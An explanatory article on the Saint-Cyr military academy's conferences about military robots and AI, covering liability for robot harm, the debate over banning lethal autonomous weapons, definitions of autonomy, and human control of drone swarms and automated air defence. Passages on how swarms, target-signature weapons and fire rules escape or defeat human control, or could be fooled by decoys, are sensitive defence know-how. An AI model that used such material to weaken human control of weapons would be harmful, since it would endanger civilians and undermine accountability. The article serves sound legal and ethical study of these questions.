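# The Saint-Cyr conferences on military robotics and artificial intelligence

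## The research centre and its first robotics conferences, 2010 to 2014

The Saint-Cyr conferences are a series of meetings on military robots, and later on military artificial intelligence, that began in Paris in 2010. The organiser is CREC, the research centre of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy in Brittany, where the French army trains its future officers. CREC dates from 1995, and its research is meant to serve that training. Most meetings are study days (*journées d'études*), one-day conferences with invited speakers. The programmes have included officers, lawyers, philosophers, engineers and arms makers. Several meetings led to proceedings, published as a book or special journal issue, often with extra chapters.

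Five people shaped the robotics work in its first years. Ronan Doaré, a jurist, directed CREC. Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the centre, organised study days with Doaré and handled the bookings. Didier Danet, a lecturer in management, headed the centre's unit on land forces. Jean-Paul Hanon edited two of the books with them, and Henri Hude, a philosopher, edited the first with Doaré.

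A military robot is, roughly, a machine that does a soldier's task with nobody on board. The Académie des technologies' *Comments on military robotics* (2015) lists these tasks as observation, reconnaissance, mine clearance and, for armed drones, strikes. The attraction is that the operator can stay away from the battlefield. Most robots in service in 2010 were teleoperated, meaning that a human controlled them from a distance. Lethal autonomous weapon systems (SALA in the French abbreviation) are more contentious. Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described them in *Rapport du Rapporteur spécial sur les exécutions extrajudiciaires, sommaires ou arbitraires* as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The word "autonomous" was itself later disputed. Anyone who uses such machines in a war must obey international humanitarian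 law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges fighters to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

### A study day on the law, December 2010

On Tuesday 14 December 2010 CREC held a day on the legal aspects of ground robots at the École militaire, the defence ministry's college complex in Paris. The programme, CREC's *Robots militaires terrestres* (2010), lists the hours as 9 a.m. to 5.15 p.m. and the charge for people from industry as 30 euros. Major General Éric Bonnemaison, who commanded the Saint-Cyr schools, and Guy Teissier, who chaired the National Assembly's defence committee, were to open the day. Captain Cédric Fragata, from the defence ministry's legal directorate, was then to survey the unresolved legal questions.

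Thirteen people were due to speak. Four were academics, three were serving officers and three were engineers or company representatives. The other three were a civilian official from the defence ministry, a barrister from Nantes and Teissier. At least five of the thirteen worked on law, and none came from a humanitarian organisation. The companies listed on the programme were EADS, the aerospace group now called Airbus, and BA Systèmes, which makes automated vehicles for factories.

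The morning dealt with legal problems from industry's point of view. One talk was to cover the legal problems that manufacturers face when drones and ground robots are used together on the same mission. Another was about what would carry over to the military from the technical standards that already governed civilian robotics. A third, presumably by Robin Jaulmes, who designed very short-range drone systems, tried to extend the legal thinking on infantry-portable drones under 25 kilograms to ground robots. A fourth drew on real human catastrophes to examine the legal trouble that robots might cause in similar situations. Most of this is reasoning by analogy, which suggests that little law had been written specifically for ground robots.

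In the afternoon the lawyers had the more general questions: who is responsible when an army uses a ground robot, what robots change for humanitarian law, and whether international law treats a ground robot like a drone. One talk was on civil liberties and how much room a peacekeeping force has between total surveillance and individual freedom. Éric Germain, the ministry official, was to speak on how the international rules might change. The day was to close with plans for a CREC research programme called "robotisation of the battlefield".

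### Who answers for an injured civilian

In the simplest case behind those questions, a French unit on a mission abroad sends a tracked robot down a street, and the robot injures a passer-by. The victim could seek redress from the soldier at the controls, the commander who sent it, the French state or the manufacturer.

The defence ministry's armaments college, CHEAr, had examined much of this six years before CREC's conference. Its *Réflexions juridiques sur les conflits opposant les robots et les soldats* (2004) finds that the victim has little recourse against the state. If the unit was fighting, French law excludes state liability for damage from military operations. International law would hold France responsible only for a breach of humanitarian law, and even then foreign courts cannot try France and an international court needs its consent. If the unit was keeping the peace or standing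 in for a failed administration, the victim could conceivably bring a claim in the French courts. But the agreement between France and the host country usually directs such claims towards an amicable settlement, and it can rule out every other route in advance. French administrative judges also hold that they cannot award compensation for harm done during operations abroad.

It is easier to bring a case against the operator or the commander. A criminal judge will try to tie the injury to a human act, most likely that of the person steering the robot or of the superior who ordered its use. CHEAr thought that robots changed little here, except that the machine stands between the act and the injury, which weakens the causal link, and that intent becomes hard to prove if the robot does part of the work by itself. For damages, French law separates a service fault, which a soldier commits within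 his duties, from a personal fault, which he commits outside them. The state takes the soldier's place as defendant for a service fault, but he pays for a personal fault himself. So if an operator following orders misjudges a corner, the claim goes back to the state, which is hard to sue. The international criminal courts try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide, and an accident with a robot is very unlikely to count as any of these.

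The 2004 study covers only the state and its agents as defendants and leaves out manufacturers. CREC's programme set aside half a day for industry.

Three of the afternoon's scheduled speakers, Doaré, Thierry Daups and Éric Pomès, later wrote on the subject in a collective book, *Drones et killer robots*, edited by Doaré, Danet and de Boisboissel (2015). Danet's introduction, which is online as Theatrum Belli's *Drones et « killer robots »*, gives the majority view that there is no "legal vacuum" around military robots and that the fear of one is inept. He gives the example of judges applying Articles 1382 and following of the French Civil Code, the general rules on liability for fault, to road accidents, although the articles are older than the car. Danet concedes that dividing responsibility among several parties can be complicated, but he thinks the same is true of medical negligence and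 industrial accidents, and that robots are therefore not a special case.

Caroline Brandao, a lawyer from the Red Cross movement, reached the same conclusion for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. She argued that new technology has to conform to existing law, though some problems may call for additional rules. *In times of remote-control war*, Ryfman's review of the book for a humanitarian journal, describes her as too optimistic and attributes this to her institutional position.

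Two other contributors, Alexandre Mayol and Julie David, wanted to change more, but they opposed giving robots legal personality, which would turn property into something that can itself bear responsibility. They proposed a clearer split of responsibilities among the parties, safety measures at every stage of design and manufacture, and a system to trace and register each machine. The register is the most practical idea in the book for the injured passer-by, because it would at least show who owned the robot and who built it.

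Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) reached the opposite conclusion the same year, though only for fully autonomous weapons. A commander answers for a subordinate's crime if he knew or should have known of it and could have prevented or punished it, but these tests assume that the subordinate is a human who commits a crime. The organisation also listed among the obstacles to a civil claim the legal immunity of military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law, and it discussed a no-fault compensation system.

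The two camps are partly discussing different machines. Danet's car analogy works well for a teleoperated robot, which has a human driver, and for the question of who pays. It works less well for criminal guilt, which requires intent, and the 2004 study identified problems there once a robot was even semi-autonomous. The study also expressed less confidence than Danet about compensation. It left open whether states' existing duties of care would be enough for the victims of autonomous robots, and whether international law needed a rule of liability for damage done by things. It suggested stopping at teleoperation. Even if there is "no legal vacuum", the law that applies may well leave an injured passer-by without compensation.

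### From the talks to the books

The December legal day had a companion meeting on 18 June 2010, also at the École militaire. *Les robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (Doaré and Hude, 2011) collects the talks from both days in a little over 200 pages on the ethical and legal aspects of battlefield robots. Most of the ethical material presumably came from the June meeting, since the December one was about law.

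CREC held the next meeting on its own campus at Coëtquidan and made it international. *La guerre robotisée* (Danet, Hanon and de Boisboissel, 2012) contains the talks from 9 and 10 November 2011, though another library record gives 11 November as the last day. According to the library summary, the starting point was a complaint that robots were already on the battlefield but the hierarchy and the strategists had not yet properly absorbed them. The subject had widened, and contributors described the robots they expected and asked how these would affect strategy and the outlook of military personnel. *Robots létaux autonomes* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2012) reports that an army staff objective envisaged autonomous robots in the French army by about 2035. The objective is dated 10 November 2011, coincidentally the second day of the meeting.

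An American edition, *Robots on the battlefield* (Doaré, Danet and colleagues, 2014), brought the work to English readers through the Combat Studies Institute Press, a US Army publisher at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Gott (2014), in *Robots on the Battlefield*, announced it on 13 January as a joint project with Saint-Cyr and recommended it to commanders, planners and national policy makers. According to the French defence library's record, it includes chapters from two earlier books, *La guerre robotisée* and a collection on the benefits and limits of battlefield robots for soldiers, edited by Vaclav Krivanek and Alexandr Stefek. The record does not list the chapters. A second record includes robots and civil liberties among the book's topics. A talk on the December 2010 programme covered the same subject, so the book may also include some material from the legal day.

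### The tactical case and the ethical one

In his chapter of the 2015 book, de Boisboissel made the tactical case for robots, arguing that they can multiply what soldiers can do, or replace them where danger, boredom or contamination takes a needless toll on them. Danet's introduction gives examples of such work: crossing ground that may hold chemical weapons, advancing with no information about the enemy's positions, and watching a site day and night.

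On 18 August 2008 a Taliban force ambushed about 100 French paratroopers in the Uzbin valley, near Kabul, and killed ten French soldiers. It was France's biggest loss since it sent troops to Afghanistan. In an *Economist* article, *Robots go to war* (2012), de Boisboissel said that a single flying robot scout might have spared them. Nobody can test that claim, but the scout would have needed only a camera, with no weapon or autonomy. In CREC's *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (2022), he argued that a robot can also give a soldier confidence, provided that it carries equipment that helps to protect him.

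Ground robots also have drawbacks. Dylan Rieutord, an army officer, noted in Theatrum Belli's *Enjeux de la robotique militaire terrestre* that current robots are fragile, that the link between operator and machine can distract infantrymen from their mission, and that a robot cannot take prisoners or question them. In 2017 he also compiled a database of 120 ground robots from five countries. About 64% of the French robots were sensor robots, while 71% of the Chinese ones and 52% of the Russian ones were for combat. Rieutord warned that the list was incomplete and mixed prototypes with robots in service.

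The 2015 book has chapters on ethics by Dominique Lambert, a philosopher and physicist; Thierry Pichevin, a military engineer; and George Lucas, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy. They start from the position that research on military robots should continue, and argue that engineers must be able to put ethical principles into a robot's software and cannot leave the ethics to others or to a later stage. The French general Michel Yakovleff had likewise argued in Revue Défense Nationale's *Eurosatory 2012* (2012) for thinking through the algorithms that will govern robots' behaviour, including the ethics, before designing the machines.

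This depends on whether anyone can write such principles as code. Heyns had left open how far programmers could make a lethal robot comply with humanitarian law. Programming a robot to stay out of a marked hospital is much easier than programming it to judge whether the likely civilian deaths are out of proportion to the value of a target. Lambert later wrote in CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022) that supervision requires deep thought about when and where a human may delegate important powers to a machine. He added that high-intensity combat can push even states that care about the law towards serious violations of it.

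### The 2015 book and the argument over a ban

The full title of the 2015 book is *Drones et killer robots: faut-il les interdire ?* ("should they be banned?"). It is probably not a volume of conference proceedings, although its editors were conference organisers and the Fondation Saint-Cyr supported it. The 2011 volume has *actes* (proceedings) in its subtitle, but this one does not. Danet mentions no CREC meeting in his introduction, and at one point he calls the text a *rapport* (report). The occasion he does mention is the discussion of SALA that states had begun in Geneva in spring 2014, under the treaty on conventional weapons.

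Jean-Marie Fardeau, then director of Human Rights Watch in France, argued for a preventive ban on fully autonomous weapons. According to Ryfman, his reasons were that such weapons cannot respect humanitarian law, lack human emotions, make it easier to go to war, and leave it unclear who is responsible for the damage.

Pomès replied that the existing rules are enough to prevent and punish abuses. That answers the first and last reasons only if a court can find a human to hold responsible under those rules, which is the difficulty in the passer-by's case. The Académie des technologies disagreed with Fardeau about emotions, arguing that a robot without feelings might in some cases be more objective than a human and behave more ethically. Both can be right, because a machine lacks the fear or rage that leads a soldier to shoot a civilian, but also the pity that might stop him.

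On the third reason, Danet denied that wars become more frequent or more violent as technology advances. He thought the problem with armed drones was the American policy of targeted killing, which would have continued by other means if the drones had been banned. Pomès was less categorical in *Robotisation et sécurité internationale*. He thought that robots can add to international insecurity and, under certain conditions, help remedy it.

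Danet's own chapter is the harshest on the ban, which he called a "road to hell paved with good intentions". He argued that the killer robot did not exist, so a treaty would be regulating science fiction, and that there was no hurry because the robots in use were remote-controlled. He also argued that nobody could say exactly what the ban would cover, because autonomy in the full sense means giving oneself one's own law, which only humans do. A ban on something so vague, he concluded, would have no effect on anyone's behaviour, like many other rules.

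Ryfman found this rigorous but "somewhat peremptory", because it assumes the technology will not change. He also conceded to Danet's side that the campaign for a ban, which began in 2013, did not seem to have slowed the development of these weapons at all.

Two press reports from 2026, cited by de Roucy Rochegonde (2026), cast doubt on the claim that killer robots do not exist. One describes a battle in Ukraine that robots alone won, and the other describes fully autonomous drones that killed soldiers for the first time. Danet's point about definitions holds up better. Those drones are autonomous by Heyns's standard, which requires only that a weapon select and attack its targets without a human, but not by Danet's, because they did not choose their own law.

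## What counts as an autonomous weapon: the conferences of 2016, 2018 and 2021

On 8 December 2016, CREC held a conference at the gendarmerie's headquarters in Issy-les-Moulineaux, just outside Paris, on what teleoperation, automatism and autonomy mean in military robotics. An automatism is a task that a machine carries out by fixed or learned procedures, without a human stepping in. On 6 February 2018, the centre held another conference, at the École militaire, on "legal and ethics by design", the idea that engineers should build legal and ethical rules into a weapon while they design and develop it.

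Both meetings led to *Autonomie et létalité en robotique militaire* (2018), a 264-page special issue of the *Cahiers de la Revue Défense Nationale* from CReC Saint-Cyr (also spelled CREC). The issue is labelled "enriched proceedings" on its cover, so a chapter may not have been given as a talk. One chapter cites a European Parliament vote of September 2018, seven months after the later conference.

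The third meeting took place on 9 November 2021 at Balard, the defence ministry's headquarters in Paris. CReC Saint-Cyr's *Inscription individuelle pour le colloque* (2021), the registration page, gives the hours as 8.45 a.m. to 6 p.m. and the subject as autonomy in lethal weapons. The French Red Cross co-organised the meeting, whereas the December 2010 programme had included no humanitarian organisation.

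### From remote control to autonomy

French joint military doctrine grades machines as teleoperated, supervised, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous. These grades appear in the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021), an opinion that the armed forces minister had requested. Another common scale, described by the think tank Ifri (2022), is based on the human's position. Someone "in the loop" has to approve the machine's action, someone "on the loop" watches and can interrupt it, and someone "out of the loop" does neither.

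A single autonomy grade for a whole machine can mislead, because a drone may hold its altitude by itself and still need a human for every shot. According to Ifri, French doctrine is therefore based on how far each function is automated. The French Defence Ethics Committee likewise separated "low-level" functions, such as holding altitude, camouflage and keeping contact, from critical ones, such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. It saw no particular ethical problem in automating the low-level functions.

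Roboticists also use a narrower term, "decisional autonomy". A machine has it if it can work independently of any other agent, calculate what to do and carry out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, all within a specification that people have written. A car that drives itself to an address that a person has chosen qualifies.

### Ganascia's argument

The special issue's most sceptical argument about killer robots rests on the difference between choosing a destination and driving to it. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2018), in *La révolution de l’Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, began from Danet's sense of autonomy as giving oneself one's own law, which is also the meaning of its Greek roots. The word first applied to cities and states, and Enlightenment philosophers extended it to individuals who choose their own maxims. A car that was autonomous in this sense might refuse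 to go to the swimming pool because the parking is inconvenient or because it preferred to do something else. A weapon would ignore its orders and pick targets by its own criteria. Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne Université, thought that no remotely responsible soldier would want such an unpredictable weapon.

Engineers mean something else by "autonomous". A person gives their autonomous car a destination, such as the swimming pool, and the car works out the steering, braking and gear changes from its camera and GPS data. No human takes part in the chain of material causes from the sensors to the wheels. Ganascia thought this should be called automatism, and he put AI programs in the same category. They choose their actions, but only to reach goals people have set or collect rewards people have defined.

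Ganascia then turned to the usual definition of a SALA, which is close to Heyns's, and argued that all its ambiguity is in the verb "select", which may only mean sorting. People decide beforehand that the weapon should hit a tank, a man or even a certain face, and a program learns from labelled examples what that target looks like on radar or in infrared. The weapon then fires at whatever matches. He saw nothing new in this, since weapons that need no AI in any proper sense already select their targets and go off without a human. His examples were mines and the guns that reportedly stand on the border between the two Koreas, which detect movement, sound an alarm, call out warnings and then fire.

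"Select" may also mean that the weapon itself determines what it will attack, which would be a real break with the past. Ganascia thought the open letters that AI researchers signed in 2015 and 2017 had to mean this, because they announced a revolution in warfare on the scale of gunpowder or the atomic bomb. But nothing in the state of AI showed how to build such a weapon, or even what kind of thing it would be. He concluded that the fear of a new generation of SALA revolutionising war had little basis.

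He also thought the public was wrong to tie SALA so closely to AI. A mine kills without AI, and an AI that suggests targets to an operator or jams enemy radio is not a lethal autonomous weapon. He was more interested in using automatisms to help people stick to their own intentions. If a fighter pilot blacks out under acceleration, the autopilot can hold the heading and altitude until the pilot comes round, and in that sense it makes the pilot more autonomous.

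### A weapon that looks for a radar signature

Ganascia gives the example of a weapon that is an automatism because it is programmed to hit everything with a given radar signature. Suppose a commander loads the signature of an enemy air-defence vehicle and sends the weapon over a valley for an hour. It flies back and forth, compares each echo with the signature and dives on the first close match. On Ganascia's account, the weapon has no more will of its own than a mine, because the commander decided what kind of object to destroy and the program only sorted echoes.

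But the commander did not choose the vehicle that the weapon hit, and could not have predicted where or when it would strike. The vehicle may have been parked beside a school, its crew may have been surrendering, or it may have been a lorry with a similar echo. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to consider these possibilities, and the signature does not reveal any of them. The weapon therefore fits Heyns's definition and raises the legal problems that worried him, although it never set a goal.

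The comparison with mines doesn't help Ganascia much either. A mechanism isn't acceptable just because it is old. Most states, including France, have renounced anti-personnel mines under a 1997 treaty, largely because soldiers and children alike can set them off. Mines also stay where they are laid, whereas an autonomous weapon may move.

His treatment of unpredictability is also incomplete. At the start of the chapter he observes that engineers increasingly use "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour is both unpredictable and effective, but he later counts unpredictability only against weapons that would choose their own goals. Dominique Lambert, an associate researcher at the centre, explained in his 2022 paper for CREC how ordinary automatic systems can get out of control. When many machines react to each other at high speed, feedback can amplify a small disturbance until nobody controls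 the result. A program that keeps learning without supervision during a fight can also drift from the purpose its users gave it. Lambert accepted that a machine with some autonomy will do things its operator did not strictly prescribe. He wanted military and political intentions to limit what it could do, partly so that someone could still answer for the outcome.

Within CREC's circle, Lambert's paper comes closest to this objection. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that sensors, software and machine processes replace human decisions about life and death. The ICRC's objection applies to the weapon over the valley whether or not that weapon has goals. Since 2015 the ICRC has called on states to agree international limits. The French Red Cross, which co-organised the 2021 conference, belongs to the same movement but is a separate body. Damien Cottier's 2022 report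 for a Council of Europe committee, *L’Émergence des systèmes d’armes létales autonomes (SALA)*, adopted the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Ganascia was probably right that the open letters made these weapons sound like a new kind of being. But his argument is no reason to think the weapons he calls automatisms are lawful or safe.

### Writing the law into the machine

Legal and ethics by design attempts to deal with such problems before the weapon exists. To code a rule, engineers have to turn it into something a machine can measure, fit sensors that measure it reliably, set a threshold and decide what happens when the reading is doubtful. Then someone has to test the whole system in conditions like those of real combat.

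Several rules are easy to code for the weapon over the valley. Coordinates can be used to limit it to the valley, and a clock to limit it to the hour. Known schools and hospitals can be listed with an exclusion radius around each. The weapon can be programmed not to attack when a target is a poor match, and to keep a log for investigators. The French Defence Ethics Committee later recommended similar measures. It wanted commanders to set an objective, limits in space and time, and rules of engagement for every mission, with emergency deactivation where that made sense. It also said no machine should be able to give another machine a mission beyond the original limits without approval from the chain of command.

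Telling a fighter from a civilian is harder. The committee gave the example of a soldier facing an armed person with the build of an adult and the features of a child. The right response depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals in the surroundings, and soldiers do not always respond the same way. The committee considered it very difficult to program a machine for such situations.

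Proportionality is harder still. To apply the rule as worded in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a program would need to estimate the expected civilian harm and the "concrete and direct" military advantage. It might roughly estimate the harm by counting the people near the vehicle and multiplying by the chance that the blast kills each of them. But the advantage depends on the commander's plan, which no sensor on the weapon can detect. The same air-defence vehicle matters a great deal an hour before friendly helicopters cross the valley, and hardly at all once the operation is cancelled.

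Even with both numbers, the program would need a threshold at which *H* becomes excessive for a given *A*, and the law sets no ratio. An engineer could pick one, but would then be deciding the moral question months in advance for every attack the weapon might make. Cottier similarly treats proportionality as a matter of values and interpretation that needs human judgement. Jeangène Vilmer had written much the same in his 2012 article for the French Foreign Ministry, arguing that destroying a building with civilians inside is not necessarily illegal, because legality depends on the military objective, and that even humans argue endlessly about such cases.

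His article also presents the case in favour, including the argument by Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, that robots could come to behave more ethically than soldiers. A more modest proposal is to have robots film the soldiers they work with, detect violations of humanitarian law and send the data up the chain of command. Soldiers might behave better with a robot watching, and the recordings could clear those who had reacted properly. This seems much more feasible than programming a robot to judge proportionality, since the robot can flag an incident and leave the judgement to a human.

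Alternatively, the commander can judge proportionality before launch, while the code keeps the weapon within the area and period that judgement covers. This works as long as the area stays roughly as the commander saw it, so an hour may be acceptable over open sea but far too long over a busy road.

Lambert preferred to start earlier, with international procedures to stop the development of weapons that could by their nature escape human control. These would follow the spirit of Article 36 of the same protocol, which obliges states to determine whether a weapon they are studying, developing or acquiring would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.

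### The ethics committee draws a line

The armed forces minister put the question of SALA to the committee on 10 January 2020, and the committee delivered its opinion on 29 April 2021. The committee started from a position close to Danet and Ganascia's. It held that a machine's autonomy rests on automatisms, which depend on programs, which follow rules set by humans. The committee used "autonomy" only in the roboticists' sense and tried to avoid describing machines in human terms.

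It then divided weapons with high-level automated functions into two categories. A SALA can change its own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, beyond the limits set for its use, and can calculate a decision to act without the command having assessed the situation. A SALIA is a lethal weapon system that *integrates* autonomy. The command assesses the situation and, on its own responsibility, assigns the system certain critical tasks, under conditions and within limits of time and space. Technical safeguards must prevent failures and misuse, and must keep the command from giving up its assessment of the situation or the reporting afterwards.

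Whether the weapon over the valley is a SALA depends on whose definition one takes.

| Source of the definition | What makes a weapon a SALA | Does the valley weapon count? |
|---|---|---|
| Heyns | Once activated, it selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Yes |
| French members of parliament, 2020 | It chooses and engages a target alone in a changing environment | Yes, if matching a signature counts as choosing |
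| Ganascia, on the reading he considers new | It determines for itself what to attack | No |
| France at the Geneva talks, August 2019 | It can define or alter its mission without human approval and use lethal force without any human control | No |
| French Defence Ethics Committee | It can change its own rules beyond the limits set for its use | No |

The committee would class the valley weapon as a SALIA, or perhaps only as an automated weapon. It put naval mines and proximity fuses in the automated group because they have one main sensor and one main reaction. The safeguards it proposed apply mostly to SALIA, so a crude weapon that kills on a single sensor reading could receive less scrutiny than a sophisticated one.

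The committee rejected SALA outright, including their manufacture and export. It argued that they would break the chain of command, violate the constitutional principle that the state must have free use of its armed forces, give no assurance of complying with humanitarian law, and be contrary to military ethics. It wanted research on autonomy to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against SALA used by others.

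France gives up little by this refusal for now. The committee remarked that the official French definitions describe an extreme case, systems outside all human control, and that no such systems exist yet under those definitions. Some experts consider a machine that rewrites its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a human must have programmed it to do so. The committee still thought that such weapons were conceivable in the medium term and that terrorist groups or some states might want them. In 2020 the members of parliament maintained that SALA did not exist. By June 2025 the strategy institute FMES (2025) found that position difficult to maintain.

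The committee's approval of SALIA matters more in practice. Commanders may use them on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The committee's reasons included missiles flying at more than five times the speed of sound and swarms of small armed drones able to overwhelm a base's defences, both of which may leave humans too little time to react. It also listed risks: operators who do not understand the system, responsibility divided among so many people that nobody is accountable, cyberattacks, escalation, and the temptation to overuse weapons that keep one's own soldiers safe.

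It also conceded that a commander might occasionally benefit from a machine that exceeded its limits. It therefore argued that the boundary between SALIA and SALA should not depend on proper use alone, and called for certification or design features to maintain it.

In March 2018 the minister, Florence Parly, had promised that a human would be in the loop at all times. If that means approving each attack, the definition of a SALIA is looser, because a commander may hand over engagement itself. The valley weapon could therefore fire without anyone approving the shot. According to ActuIA, the ministry responded at first that it would study the opinion carefully, and it condemned weapons that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the initial limits. The committee defines a SALA in almost the same words.

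CREC may have influenced the opinion, but the committee's account of its method contains no direct sign of this. The committee says it read publications and heard from competent people, and it praises the contributions of soldiers and defence think tanks, but it doesn't name any of them there.

The opinion in turn clearly influenced the 2021 conference, held six months later, which devoted one of its four sessions to the committee's thinking and conclusions. According to the library record of the 220-page proceedings, CReC Saint-Cyr's *Les enjeux de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux* (2022), the other sessions covered what is at stake in autonomy, the position of French diplomats and politicians, and whether the weapons need a stronger ethical and legal framework. Danet had dismissed the idea of a legal vacuum in 2015, but the organisers of the 2021 conference, who now included a humanitarian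 body, treated the adequacy of the existing rules as an open question.

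## Artificial intelligence in command and simulation: the study days since 2019

In 2019 CREC began a research programme on artificial intelligence with support from Nexter, the French maker of armoured vehicles and artillery now called KNDS France. The research programme has led to five study days. CReC Saint-Cyr's *Intelligence Artificielle et commandement militaire* (2023), the event programme for the 2023 day, gives the dates of the first four. CReC Saint-Cyr's *IA et simulation* (2024) is the event programme for the fifth.

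| Date | Theme |
|---|---|
| 30 January 2019 | AI in the service of defence |
| 3 December 2020 | AI and the mass of data from the battlefield |
| 24 November 2021 | Behavioural engineering within AI |
| 28 September 2023 | AI and military command |
| 14 November 2024 | AI and simulation |

There is no record of an AI study day in 2025 or 2026. CREC also held meetings with the armed forces' biomedical research institute on the limits of the human soldier, covering sleep in 2021, stress in 2022 and cognitive overload in March 2024 (CReC Saint-Cyr, *Soldat augmenté Surcharge cognitive*, 2024). The two organisations also held meetings on neuroscience in May 2023 and December 2024 (CReC Saint-Cyr, *Neurosciences et monde militaire*, 2024).

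### Commanding a swarm

In 2023 the organisers asked how AI would change, in practice, the way officers command on operations. They divided the day into sessions on preparing a mission, conducting it and analysing it afterwards. The programme sets out their questions at length but lists the talks only by title. It uses the ethics committee's term SALIA for systems to which a commander delegates some decisions, and extends it to non-lethal systems, although the L stands for "lethal".

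Their main example of delegation was the swarm, a group of robots that coordinate among themselves. An officer and her soldiers cannot steer every robot in a large swarm, so she leaves the steering to its collective software and keeps control of the group as a whole.

Suppose a lieutenant has thirty drones to search a wood. She marks the boundary, sets a time limit and asks for reports of vehicles. The software divides the wood into strips and sends each drone to the nearest strip that no other drone has searched. If the enemy shoots one down, the drones near it divide up the area it had left to search. The lieutenant does not tell any drone where to fly and cannot say which one will be over a particular spot in ten minutes. This hardly matters for a search, because she can put the village next to the wood out of bounds.

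A swarm's autonomy matters more once its drones are armed. In *Forger aujourd’hui les chefs de demain* (2025), the magazine of the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, de Boisboissel describes a video from Ukraine in which three drones attack a Russian T-90 tank. One targets the fuel tank, another targets the optics on the turret, and the third destroys the tank once it can no longer see or move. He expects swarms to organise such attacks by themselves and adapt them to what the target does. An officer would then order the destruction of a tank, and the software would work out how to do it.

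The French army is already building a unit on this principle. Its Pendragon project is meant to have 75 cooperating drones and ground robots, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Déplacement de Catherine Vautrin, ministre des Armées et des Anciens combattants*, which also announced a demonstration of automated identification and firing. About 15 soldiers would run the unit, according to CNews' *В Европе тестируют подразделение боевых роботов, способное решать задачи пехотной роты* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in Le Point. That is about five machines per soldier, or more if some of the soldiers have other jobs. Some of the trials took place on CREC's campus, including one that began in January 2026 with a hydrogen-powered ground robot, as Army Recognition's *French Army tests hydrogen-powered Hermione UGV* (2026) reported.

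Jamming is another reason to delegate. De Boisboissel thinks it will push armies towards drones that navigate, find their target and fire by themselves, because both sides in Ukraine jam the radio links. But an officer who has lost the link cannot call the swarm back. Engineers could program the drones to return when they lose contact, but then the enemy could defeat the swarm by jamming it, which the autonomy was supposed to prevent.

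### Fifty drones in a hundred seconds

The organisers also raised a harder case, the saturation attack, in which the enemy sends more threats at once than the defenders can handle. They wrote that a unit's survival might depend on a few thousandths of a second, and asked how a commander could control a system built to react that fast. Such attacks are now common. Russia launched 188 drones at Ukraine in one night in November 2024, a record at the time according to the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, and the French Sénat (2026) lists the saturation of enemy defences among the normal combat uses of drones.

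Suppose fifty drones fly at a base at 108 km/h, roughly the cruising speed of the Russian Lancet, and the radar detects them three kilometres away. They cover 30 metres a second, so the defenders have 100 seconds, or two seconds per drone. An officer who takes ten seconds to check and approve each shot will have dealt with ten when the other forty arrive.

Little of the attack happens in milliseconds, since one of these drones moves only three centimetres in a thousandth of a second. Reactions that fast matter in the last instants, for example when a vehicle's protection system has to stop a rocket fired from across the street. The whole attack lasts long enough for a human to act, but not to approve every shot.

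A commander can write the rules of engagement before an attack. Theatrum Belli's *Le militaire et l’intelligence artificielle* gives the example of an anti-missile battery whose commander classifies an aircraft as hostile if it flies on a given heading, at a given speed and altitude, and its transponder does not answer the friend-or-foe signal. The battery automatically fires at anything hostile and never at anything unknown. The radar, computer and launcher complete the sequence in a few tenths of a second. The commander exercises command each time he or she changes the rules to suit a new situation.

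This is real control, but only over a category of target, as with the weapon over the valley and its radar signature. A rescue helicopter with a dead transponder counts as hostile under the rule if it strays onto the wrong heading at the wrong speed and height. An enemy who works out the settings can also fly just outside them, or send cheap decoys that match them until the battery runs out of missiles.

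The officer can monitor the attack as a whole, close a sector, hold fire on a group that looks wrong or shut the battery down. She cannot assess individual shots, and will usually notice a mistake only after the missile has launched. If the attack is real, she may lose the base by shutting the battery down, so she has to be very sure in very little time. It might work better to let the battery handle clear cases alone and send doubtful ones to a human, though a competent attacker would then try to make every case doubtful.

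Investigators can later use the logs to find out what the radar recorded, which rule the computer applied and who had set it. The commander can then tighten the rule before the next night, but this comes too late to help the helicopter's crew. If a neural network classified the helicopter as hostile, the log may show that classification but not the reason for it. The 2023 day had a session on after-action analysis, but the talks were about understanding the manoeuvre, presenting the causes of events as a narrative and learning more about the enemy. No title mentions establishing who was at fault.

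The organisers wanted the military hierarchy to remain responsible throughout. De Boisboissel has since argued that only the commander is a moral agent who can give military action a meaning, and so must always answer for the machines. This argument is convincing when the commander chose the rules and knows how the system behaves, but it is hard on a lieutenant who takes over the battery at midnight, with settings from brigade headquarters and a classifier that the manufacturer trained. She is formally responsible for the helicopter, but she may have had no realistic chance of saving it. Whoever set the rules, tested the classifier and approved it for service should probably carry more of the blame.

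### The chain of command and the algorithm's advice

Under the principle of subsidiarity, a superior in an army's chain of command sets the aim and leaves decisions about how to reach it to the lowest level that can make them well. The organisers feared that machines exchanging information directly with each other would erode these levels of command.

If a drone spots a gun and sends its position straight to another drone, which destroys the gun, the captain in charge of that ground may learn about it from the explosion. The captain can also be bypassed from above, because a colonel who sees everything the captain sees will be tempted to give the captain's orders for him. De Boisboissel's account of Ukraine shows how this can happen, since small drones there send live video to a sharing platform that higher headquarters find very useful.

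The organisers asked what level of control an army needs and where in the chain of command to put it. A panel of three staff officers was apparently due to discuss delegation and control by an officer and that officer's immediate superior. One sensible arrangement would be for the captain to give the swarm its tasks and for brigade headquarters to set the area and the permitted weapons, so that neither the captain nor the software could widen those limits. Every request for an exception would then take time, which may not be available in a saturation attack.

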